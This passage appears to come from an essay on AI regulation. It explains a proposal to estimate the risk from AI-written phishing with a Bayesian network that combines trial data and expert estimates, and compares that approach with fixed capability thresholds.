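The panel also gives a 50% chance that the messages are as persuasive as an expert's and, independently, a 60% chance that filters keep up. The overall risk is then 13.6%, just under the limit. If a trial shows that the messages are as persuasive, the risk rises to 22%, which is over the limit, and the regulator has to act. If email providers then improve their filters so that the chance of keeping up is 90%, the risk falls to 13%, back under the limit, even though the AI model hasn't changed.

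Evidence for some of these inputs already exists. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 54% of people clicked on a link in phishing messages from an automated AI system. The rate was the same for messages from human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms. The study therefore supports higher estimates of both the danger and the defence.

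Where evidence is scarce, experts would fill the gaps. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting an expert's answer by her confidence and treating the weight as a sample size. For example, an estimate that 30% of people will click, with a weight of 20, counts as 6 clicks from 20 people. If a trial then finds 54 clicks from 100 people, the combined estimate is 60 out of 120, or 50%. With a weight of 200, it would be 38%. Weighting by confidence gives the most confident experts the most influence, which is risky because most of the experts in Colson and Cooke's review were not statistically accurate. Organisers would do better to base the weights on experts' answers to seed questions.

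The main advantage of a network over a Monte Carlo simulation is that a regulator could change one input at a time and see, for instance, whether better filters or a less persuasive model would do more to keep the risk below the limit. Jackson and colleagues prefer networks partly because simulations typically need historical data, but that advantage seems small, since SaferAI's ransomware model is a simulation that runs largely on expert estimates.

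The proposal is still at an early stage. There is no standard method for converting a test result into a probability in the network, and nobody has data on intolerable outcomes to check it against. Someone also has to keep the network, including its structure, up to date. A company that wanted to release a model could argue for a more optimistic estimate of how well the filters work instead of making the model safer, and the regulator would need independent evidence to refuse.

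A fixed threshold is easier to enforce, because the company and the regulator can both see whether a test result is above it. The regulator could combine the two approaches by publishing a capability threshold that applies for six months, then using the network to decide whether changes in attacks or defences justify a new one.
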